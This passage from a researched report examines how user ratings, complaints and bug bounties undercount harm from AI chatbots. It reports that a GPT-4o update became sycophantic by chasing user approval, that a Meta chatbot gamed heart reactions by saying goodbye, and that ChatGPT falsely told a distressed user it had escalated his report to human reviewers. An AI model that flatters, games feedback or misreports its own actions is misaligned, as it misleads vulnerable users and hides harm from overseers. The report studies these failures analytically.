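| Thumbs-down as a share of ratings | 36% | 31% | 47% |

In the first year, 36% of ratings are thumbs-down, although only 10% of answers are bad. If bad answers then rise to 15% but dissatisfied users tire of rating, the thumbs-down share drops to 31%. That is still about twice the true rate, but the company would wrongly conclude from the drop that its product had improved.

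If everyone tires equally, the number of thumbs-down still falls by a quarter, but their share of ratings rises to 47%. The share moves in the right direction because equal fatigue reduces both kinds of rating by the same proportion. A company that tracks ratings should therefore look at the share as well as the count.

Nobody has published data on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users tire of rating first. Dissatisfied users may tire faster, because they are more likely to rate in the hope that the company will fix something. But satisfied users could lose interest first, once the novelty of the product wears off. The share of thumbs-down ratings would then rise even if the answers were as good as before.

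Fatigue can also distort the correction. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend that a company set its priors once and keep them for as long as the rating buttons stay the same, but users can tire of a button that hasn't changed. In the example, if only dissatisfied users had tired, a company that still assumed they were five times as likely to rate as satisfied users would estimate that 8% of answers were bad in the second year, down from 10%. The true figure would be 15%.

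### Harm that users like

Even if a company could correct perfectly for reporting fatigue, it would learn how many users were satisfied, not how many were safe. Some harmful answers please the people who receive them, so collecting more ratings from these users would not reveal the harm and could make the answers look better.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

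Ratings influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

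Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users. Measures such as their ratings and how much they used it suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

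OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback was among the evidence it monitored that weekend, so users helped reveal the problem once many more of them had the model. OpenAI does not say how much of that feedback came from ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment and named other possible causes, including changes to how ChatGPT remembers users, so the episode does not show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

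Meta's work on heart reactions gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Han and colleagues trained a program to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its scores as one of three rewards in training a chatbot. They randomly assigned users to an ordinary version or to one of two versions trained to earn hearts, with at least a million prompts for each.

The version with the stronger push for hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version received about 10% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Safety scores fell for both versions. These scores came from other programs trained on experts' judgments, so they do not measure harm to users directly.

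The chatbot also learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, because people often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly. A company that tracked only hearts would have seen a clear success, even though the share of answers containing "bye" had risen from 0.7% to 2.8%.

Han and colleagues also noticed that their program sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react well when a chatbot turns them down. Thumbs ratings probably have the same problem. A person who wants help with a scam may give a thumbs-down to a refusal and a thumbs-up to an answer that helps. In such cases, more thumbs-down ratings could mean the safeguards are working.

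The largest study of how people rate potentially harmful conversations uses Anthropic's data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

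An AI system classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This pattern held for false beliefs, moral judgments and personal decisions, and was consistent across subjects.

Conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or taken on judgments that were not really theirs. These users often expressed regret, and some who had sent messages Claude wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me".

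A rating can register harm that the user recognises, but it is likely to miss a false belief for as long as the user holds it. Timing makes this worse, because someone may rate a message before sending it and regret sending it a week later. When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT's feedback features, users could not change a rating after submitting it.

Each Claude rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the tone or some useful advice rather than the harmful part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also made mistakes, and most of the conversations it flagged had only the potential to do harm.

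It is also unclear how far such preferences carry over into training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Although users seem to like disempowering replies, this selection made them neither much more nor much less common.

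The same data show how hard it is to track harm over time through ratings. The researchers had to use rated conversations to study the past because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Harm may have become more common, but the people who rated answers may also have changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to rate ordinary failures, so disempowering conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if they were no more common overall.

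## What happens when people complain to an AI company

Users can't explain what a chatbot did to them with a thumbs-down button, so they have to write to the company or find somebody else who will listen. Few of these exchanges become public. One of the best documented involves Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who spent nearly a month in 2025 caught up in delusions that ChatGPT encouraged.

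Brooks let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety and policy researcher, analyse his transcripts, which run to over a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die.

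### Allan Brooks's attempts to report ChatGPT

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that OpenAI would take the matter seriously. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said his distressed language had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later he asked about the status of his report, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

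ChatGPT had made all of this up. It had no way to send a conversation to a human reviewer, and it could not see whether an automatic system had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler by email.

Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described severe psychological effects, warned that other people might not get away in time and offered the full transcripts. He also said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and to contact the US National Security Agency. After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, he received a personal reply with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about their conversations.

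Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email and requested that support forward it to the Trust and Safety or legal team. The second reply said in general terms that chatbots can make things up, and advised him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic answer. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

Following the advice to use the thumbs-down button would have replaced a detailed complaint with a much less informative one. A thumbs-down applies to one answer, while the delusions had built up over weeks. Brooks may also have liked many of the worst answers when he first read them.

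Adler told Fortune (2025) that people know AI makes mistakes but hope humans will catch the worst cases. In this case, he said, the human safety nets did not seem to have worked as intended. He also sympathised with OpenAI, which receives an enormous number of questions and has many support staff who are not equipped to help users in crisis.

Brooks kept writing after a false promise and two unhelpful replies, so he did not show reporting fatigue. His story later appeared in The New York Times. A less determined person might have given up after the first reply, and nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of them. Brooks's case became public because it went so badly, so we cannot use it to estimate how often support staff mishandle serious complaints.

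### How a false promise can absorb a report

Users who can't find the report button will usually keep looking or give up knowing that they haven't reported anything. But if they wrongly believe ChatGPT has passed on their complaint, they have no reason to keep looking, and OpenAI receives no complaint that it could count or answer.

The false promise may also discourage the user from reporting again. When no reply comes, they will probably conclude that OpenAI read their complaint and ignored it, and expect less from reporting as a result, even though the company never had a chance to respond.

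The formula for the number of reports therefore needs another term for chatbots:

reports received = incidents × share noticed × reporting propensity × share delivered

Here reporting propensity includes attempts to report, and the share delivered is the fraction of those attempts that reach the company. Suppose 1,000 users a month try to report harm. 300 of them tell the chatbot, and the other 700 reach the company directly. If the chatbot says it cannot pass messages on and links to the reporting form, perhaps half of the 300 will use the form, and the company will receive 850 reports. If the chatbot falsely says it will escalate their complaints, perhaps only one in ten will use the form, and the company will receive 730.

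These invented figures differ by 14%, although users encountered the same harm and were equally willing to report it. An update that made the chatbot more honest about its abilities would also increase reports, and managers could mistake that increase for a rise in harm.

Brooks doubted ChatGPT's promise, but other users may believe it. Adler mentions another distressed user, whom police killed in April 2025 in what Adler describes as a suicide. This man believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Two cases are not enough to estimate how many reports are lost this way.

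Adler recommends that companies give their chatbots an up-to-date list of features and regularly test whether the chatbots describe themselves honestly. A company could also search conversations for users' attempts to report problems, since those complaints are already typed into its product. That would recover some lost reports, but staff would still have to read and answer them.

Other evidence in Brooks's conversations did not depend on his complaints. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent Brooks. This shows that software could recognise the problem, but not that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time.

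### The emails OpenAI's executives received

Some messages did reach people with the power to act. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times account of the company's response. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Altman forwarded them to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this brought the new behaviour to the company's attention.

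Many of the people who sent these emails wrote that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. People who believe that are unlikely to choose "Safety or Legal concern" from the menu on a report form. An email let them describe the experience in their own words, so a reader could recognise that something was wrong even if the sender did not.

OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore had no independent measure of the problem and could not tell from the emails how many people were affected.

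OpenAI later estimated the scale from a sample of conversations. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them had emailed an executive, the company would have received 56 emails. The estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have had these symptoms anyway. OpenAI also made the estimate after replacing the model that people were using in March.

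Individual accounts may still have influenced OpenAI more than a study did. Its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers considered encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the newspaper article, the idea was dormant for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

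Public complaints got a faster response than the emails. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April, vocal users mocked it online, and within two days the company decided to withdraw it. But OpenAI went back to the late March version, which was also among "the last couple of" updates that Altman criticized. Flattery was easy to spot and joke about, while people with delusions were privately describing something unfamiliar. There may also have been far more public complaints, so the faster response does not prove that OpenAI took the emails less seriously.

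### The staff who read disturbing conversations

Even when a company knows what to look for, someone has to decide how to respond. OpenAI sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's investigation describes the staff who read disturbing ChatGPT conversations as overstretched. Sarah, a former worker, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

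A rough calculation shows why a small team would fall behind. If each of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate had one conversation a week that needed a human reader, and each reviewer could read 100 a day, OpenAI would need 1,120 reviewers working five days a week for this one kind of harm. Software can rank conversations so that reviewers see the most urgent first, but reviewers may take a long time to reach the ones near the bottom, or never reach them.

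OpenAI also has people read conversations to improve its models, which is a different job from handling complaints. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that these people were reading users' chats, some of them sensitive and personal. A user who learns that people read ChatGPT conversations might reasonably assume that someone would notice a crisis, but the reader's task may only be to help improve the next model.

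If user reports wait in the same queue as conversations flagged by software, a backlog would also slow replies to the people who sent them. The CCDH test, in which OpenAI answered one of 20 reports about harmful answers to a supposed 13-year-old, would fit this explanation. The researchers filed each report under the correct category, suicide and self-harm or eating disorders, so a wrong choice on the form does not explain the missing replies. The only reply arrived after seven days and did not address the harmful answers or offer any next step.

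A possible, more innocent explanation is that staff treated all 20 reports as a single case, because they concerned just two conversations, and sent one reply. Even then, a real teenager would not have known what OpenAI had decided.

More reports and faster reading would not help if the company decided not to act. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the company failed to act after people there had recognised the danger.

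### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's publicised changes concern how ChatGPT behaves and which conversations the company detects. GPT-5 was less validating than its predecessor and challenged delusional thinking. An update in October 2025 was meant to make it better at recognising distress and calming conversations. OpenAI also began to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, encourage breaks in long sessions and alert parents if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. It used a router, a program that directs sensitive conversations as they happen.

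According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than the older GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, which was the problem in Brooks's case. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

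OpenAI later added safety summaries, which give the model context about a user's safety. In its own tests, the company found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. These results do not measure how many people came to harm.

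These changes help people who never complain, which matters because most people don't. They also make complaint counts harder to interpret. A fall in reports about delusions after GPT-5 could mean fewer delusions or fewer people like Brooks writing to support. OpenAI has not published the figures.

Complaints could even have made the safer model look worse. After GPT-5 came out, some users protested that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users who missed the old model knew what to complain about, but anyone the new model had kept from a delusion probably never knew it and had no reason to contact OpenAI.

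A missing alert can also mislead parents. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report in which the system did not send the warnings it was supposed to send. A parent who trusts the system may assume that no alert means their child is safe and, as with a false promise of escalation, may not look for help.

### Complaints that go elsewhere

People whose complaints to a company achieve nothing can leave a review in an app store, write to a journalist, complain to a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, or sue. They may put more effort into this than they would into a report form if they think an outsider is more likely to make the company act.

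Some people have no realistic way to complain except by suing. The families of people killed in a shooting cannot press a report button in a conversation they have never seen. By the time they learn that a chatbot was involved, a lawsuit may be the first complaint they can make.

These outside complaints reached a large audience in 2025. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

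As people move to other channels, a company's internal count can fall while complaints elsewhere grow. The following figures are invented.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a serious complaint | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| Complain to the company | 8,000 | 6,000 | −25% |
| Complain only to someone else | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |
| Tell nobody | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |

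Harm has risen by a fifth, but managers who looked only at the company's own count would think it had fallen by a quarter, and journalists and regulators who looked only at outside complaints would think it had tripled. Neither group hears from the 3,000 people who told nobody.

In this example, some people lose faith in the company and complain elsewhere, while others stop complaining altogether. The two groups look the same to the company, but the first could still provide useful information if someone collected their complaints and added them to the internal record.

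Adding the totals together would create new errors. Brooks wrote to support, appeared in a newspaper and gave his transcripts to Adler, so he could be counted three times. To avoid this, staff would have to match complaints by person and incident, which is hard when app reviews are anonymous and journalists protect their sources.

Outside complaints also arrive after varying delays. Raine died in April 2025 and his parents sued in August. A company might improve its product in June and still face more lawsuits that autumn over what happened in the spring. News coverage can add to the delay, because people may recognise their own experience only when they read about someone else's. A surge in complaints after a major story could therefore reflect earlier harm.

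Reporters and lawyers also affect which cases the public sees. Reporters look for stories that readers will follow, and lawyers need evidence that will stand up in court. Both tend to prefer severe, well-documented cases like that of Brooks, who had kept a million words of conversation. Someone who had a frightening week and deleted the chat is unlikely to appear in a news story or a lawsuit. The nearly 50 newspaper cases show that serious harm occurred around the time people used ChatGPT, but they can't show how common such harm is or prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis.

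These cases also don't measure whether people report less after a company ignores them. OpenAI's support records might make it possible to study this, because they should also include people who received a good answer and never contacted a journalist. The company would still need a way to identify later harm that doesn't depend on the same people reporting it.

Government investigators may be able to see more of a company's internal records than journalists can, because a subpoena can require the company to hand over documents. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the safety of its users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). If the states obtained OpenAI's support messages and report totals, they could check how many people in the lawsuits and news stories had first tried to tell the company.

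## Whether outside testers keep submitting flaws

Unlike people who complain about a bad conversation, outside testers often hope for payment and can take their skills to another company if they feel ignored. Losing one of their submissions can also matter more than losing one user report, because it may describe a flaw that could produce thousands of bad answers, while a user report usually concerns only one.

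As late as August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Most of the evidence on what keeps testers submitting flaws therefore comes from ordinary bug bounties for software security holes.

### From finding to fix

A tester who finds a flaw describes it in enough detail for staff to reproduce it. Triage staff check that the flaw is real, within the programme's scope and not already reported. If it passes, reviewers judge how serious it is and set the reward, and a product team decides how to fix it.

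Testers may have to wait at any of these stages. OpenAI, for example, may move a submission between its safety and security programmes, which could mean a second queue. Testers also disagree about which delay matters. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports that five of 24 interviewed hunters judged responsiveness by the time to payment, while others looked at the first reply, the severity decision or the fix. A company that acknowledges every report within a day could therefore still seem unresponsive to a tester waiting for payment.

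Flaws in language models are especially hard to confirm because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes how Google staff who cannot reproduce a flaw don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts.

If a flaw appears once in a hundred attempts, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The reviewer would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An honest tester's report could easily be rejected, or go unanswered while staff keep trying to reproduce the flaw.

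OpenAI's safety programme accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. A valid attack tried five times would therefore work at least once about 97% of the time. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it discourages testers from reporting attacks that work less often, which could still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

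### What hunters want and what puts them off

Akgul and colleagues ran three studies of bug bounty hunters. They asked 56 hunters to list whatever affected their participation, had 159 rate the importance of the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a worth, π, for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates factor j above factor k is then:

πj / (πj + πk)

Money was the most important benefit, with a worth of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170. Reputation scored just 0.048. By the formula, a hunter would rank money above learning only 53% of the time, and above reputation 80% of the time. Four interviewees said they would report a bug even without payment.

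Poor responsiveness was the biggest challenge. In the first study, 30 of the 56 hunters listed it, and it also ranked first in the ratings. Unsatisfactory responses, such as a lower reward than expected, were a close second. Five interviewees described programme managers who never replied.

Two interviewees said they might not report some potential bugs because they wanted to avoid arguments over scope. Another said frustration with a programme made exploiting a bug more attractive. Treating testers badly could therefore lead some to withhold reports and, in rare cases, to exploit the flaws they find.

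These findings make it plausible that silence drives testers away, but they don't measure how many leave. Akgul and colleagues asked separately why hunters quit a programme, then merged those answers with the ones about general challenges because the two overlapped. Some of the 30 may have complained about slow replies and carried on. The researchers also recruited mostly active hunters, so they probably missed people who had given up completely.

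Legal risk matters more to testers than to most users. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who follow its testing rules. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees considered it risky to work without one, and six would not consider a programme that lacked one. A company could therefore lose submissions by changing its legal terms, even if it answered every report.

Hunters also judge a programme by other people's experience of it. Ten interviewees used published bug reports for this, and some looked at how staff had treated the reporter. In the decision model described earlier, these reports can change P before a hunter has submitted anything.

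Google lets testers publish their findings after giving the company reasonable notice. Anthropic's bounty for model flaws requires a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need permission to reveal even a jailbreak the company has fixed. Secrecy may keep dangerous techniques from attackers, but it also prevents prospective testers from seeing how well Anthropic treated earlier ones.

### The DEF CON exercise

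At the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024, testers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and got quick answers to their reports. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The exercise tested a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had published earlier that year. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, which covers more than security holes. For example, a model that invents a legal case can harm a lawyer who relies on the answer, even though nobody has attacked the model.

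Participants had to show that a flaw was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted OLMo's documentation. A review panel ran quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It returned most submissions after the first check, usually because they gave a single example of a known problem instead of showing that the model failed systematically.

One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples. The panel then added $50 awards for interesting examples and kept $500 awards for systematic flaws. He won some of the small awards, then two large ones and a $1,000 bonus, for a total of $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

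McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small awards. That is their judgment about one person, with no comparison group, but it fits the idea that early success keeps people reporting. The small awards also encouraged participants to mass-produce examples. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for single jailbreaks.

The exercise cannot show how testers react when their reports go unanswered, because reviewers sat in the same room and volunteers helped participants improve their reports. McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without this personal help. For larger online programmes, they recommend a reputation system to filter submissions and public examples of successful reports. They also want policies that protect independent testers even when a company has no formal programme.

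### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all pay for some AI flaws, but their programmes exclude many of the problems that testers find.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on a set biological test | $50,000 | Other subjects |
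| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | $35,000 | Other subjects |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks on users' accounts or data, theft of model parameters | $20,000 | Jailbreaks and other content problems |

OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety programme in March. The programme may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news digest from Briefly, reports a $7,500 limit. The biological programme is private, and OpenAI doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made the programme permanent in 2026.

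Only testers whose applications Anthropic accepts can join its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic runs a separate public bounty for ordinary security holes. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge those reports within three business days and to try to keep the sender informed. The policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers. It gives testers an email address for reporting them, but Anthropic doesn't repeat its promise to respond within three days. Testers can therefore expect a faster answer about a flaw in Anthropic's website than about one in Claude's behaviour.

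Google pays its highest reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google does not consider a bounty the right way to handle harmful content. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask testers to report such content through the in-product feedback button, which records the model version and context staff need to diagnose the problem.

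That should help Google's engineers, but it leaves skilled testers, like ordinary users, with no reward and no promised reply. Google had other reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox point out that jailbreaks usually affect only the tester's own session, that staff struggle to tell one from another, and that a model may have infinitely many.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not give average response times in their programme descriptions. Google says that between October 2023 and December 2024 it received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, paid over $50,000 and made changes in response to about one in six reports. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give comparable totals in their descriptions.

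Google's later figures show more activity but do not form a consistent series. In 2025 it paid $890,000 for AI flaws, including $390,000 through the new programme, according to heise online's *Google*. An invitation-only event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The event paid roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the programme's first year. Total payouts therefore reveal little about how many reports Google receives or whether unrewarded testers came back.

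### When poor reports crowd out good ones

Even a company that wants to answer testers can receive more reports than it can check. This happened to curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the overload in blog posts including *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se).

curl started its bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in convincing but false reports written with AI. Each one took time to disprove, and Stenberg said they took a serious mental toll. In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. It stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

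False reports delay answers to valid ones. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a week and consistently receives five valid ones a week, but the valid share drops from 15% to 5%, roughly as it did at curl.

| | 15% valid | 5% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 33 | 100 |
| Valid reports among them | 5 | 5 |
| Added to the backlog each week | 0 | 60 |
| Backlog after four weeks | 0 | 240 |
| Wait for a report that arrives then | Under a week | Six weeks |

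A tester who reports a real flaw now waits six weeks because of other people's false reports, and can't tell that delay from indifference by the company. If the tester gives up, the share of valid reports falls further, and the team has less reason to read the rest carefully.

Quick first checks, like those at DEF CON, can prevent the backlog. If a quick check takes a tenth as long as a full review and rejects 80 of the 100 reports, the week's work equals 30 full reviews, which the team can manage. But if the check wrongly rejects one in five valid reports, one tester a week will get a form rejection for a valid report.

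A reputation system carries a similar risk. Nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said companies do not take people with little reputation seriously, and a hunter builds reputation mainly by getting reports accepted. Filtering by reputation would save the team time but could leave capable newcomers without an answer.

Stenberg rejected another remedy, charging a fee to submit a report. He thought that handling international payments would create more work and that a fee would deter some people with real findings. Hakami and colleagues proposed a refundable fee for abuse reports on social platforms. Michiel Prins, co-founder of HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, told The Stack that projects can limit AI-generated reports without ending their bounties.

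Submissions dropped after curl stopped paying for them, but the project had also moved reporting to another website, so Stenberg could not be sure why. curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. By May it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and most were now of high quality. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, counted 18 in 24 hours, as many as curl had received over two months two years earlier.

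People kept submitting after payment ended. In the decision model, the benefit of submitting (B) fell, but better AI tools probably reduced the effort (C) by more. The total number of submissions does not show whether newcomers with AI tools had replaced experienced hunters who left.

Delays continued even after the reports improved, because fixing a real vulnerability and explaining it publicly takes more work than rebutting a false report. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports and asked people to forgive slow replies. From 26 October 2026, curl told researchers to file minor vulnerabilities as public issues and to report only serious ones privately, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

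curl is a small project, but Google has had trouble too. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because most of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, writes that Google expects to give an update in early 2027. In 2025 the same programme had rewarded 62 of 192 reports, or about a third.

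Google's separate AI programme was not part of the pause, but it could face the same pressure because a false claim about a chatbot is at least as easy to generate as one about code and can be harder to disprove. An AI company could use its own models to sort reports, but it would need to check how often the models rejected genuine reports.

### Data that would settle the question

Neither the hunter studies nor the companies' figures show AI flaw submissions falling after testers got no response. Even if a company's total fell, that would not prove that the lack of response was the cause. Testers might have moved to a programme that pays more or run out of flaws that are easy to find, or the company might have narrowed its scope. Twelve of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed preferred newer programmes, mostly because they expected more bugs to remain in them.

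To isolate the effect of silence, a company would need to record when each tester submitted a flaw, when they heard back, what the company decided and whether they submitted again. Comparing testers whose reports were accepted with those whose reports were rejected would be misleading, because the first group is probably more skilled and more likely to find another flaw. It would be fairer to compare testers who sent equally good reports just before and just after a flood of reports, since their waits might differ greatly for reasons unrelated to ability.

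A single company cannot tell whether a tester who stopped submitting has quit altogether or moved to another company's programme. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, host programmes for many companies, so their records could show which happened.

Anthropic may be able to go further, because it gives accepted testers free access to a version of its model that they may use only for authorised testing. If it keeps logs of those sessions, it could compare the flaws testers appear to find with the ones they submit. If a tester kept finding flaws but stopped reporting them after hearing nothing back for a long time, that would be direct evidence of reporting fatigue. If a tester stopped logging in, Anthropic would at least know that the drop in submissions did not mean the model was safer.

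## Whether answering reporters brings reports back

If silence makes people give up, an AI company could try to keep them reporting by answering in one of several ways. An automatic receipt confirms that a report arrived. A notice of the decision tells the reporter whether staff acted, and a fuller one also gives reasons. Visible action, such as a deleted post or a filled pothole, lets the reporter see the result without being told.

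In the decision model, P is a person's estimate of the chance that a report will change anything, and C is the effort of reporting. A receipt should have little effect on P because it doesn't include the outcome. A notice of the decision can raise or lower P. Giving reasons for the decision may also lower C if they teach people what to include next time.

A company that answers every report could still lose reporters, because many truthful answers would be rejections. If Twitter had sent a decision on every Australian report of hateful conduct before its sale, more than 99 in 100 would have been rejections.

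### Thank-you messages in Overwatch

Blizzard, which makes the online shooting game Overwatch, added in-game messages that told players only when it had acted on their reports of other players. In January 2018 the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, announced that player reports had risen by 20% and incidents of abusive chat had fallen by 17%, according to Sinclair's *Overwatch director says toxicity not solved, but improving*. Kaplan said Blizzard was "restoring faith in the system."

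We can't attribute all of these results to the messages, because Blizzard made two other changes in the same period. It let console players report people for the first time, and it began to warn players who were close to a ban. Game Informer's *Blizzard Is Aggressively Pursuing Eliminating Toxicity In Overwatch* suggested that console reporting might explain a decent portion of the figures. Console reporting could even explain the whole rise in reports. If PC players sent 1,000 reports a month before and after the changes, just 200 a month from console players would produce a 20% increase, without anyone becoming more willing to report.

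The warnings alone could have reduced abusive chat. Blizzard also searched YouTube for clips of bad behaviour and punished the players in them, which could have reduced abusive chat without relying on reports.

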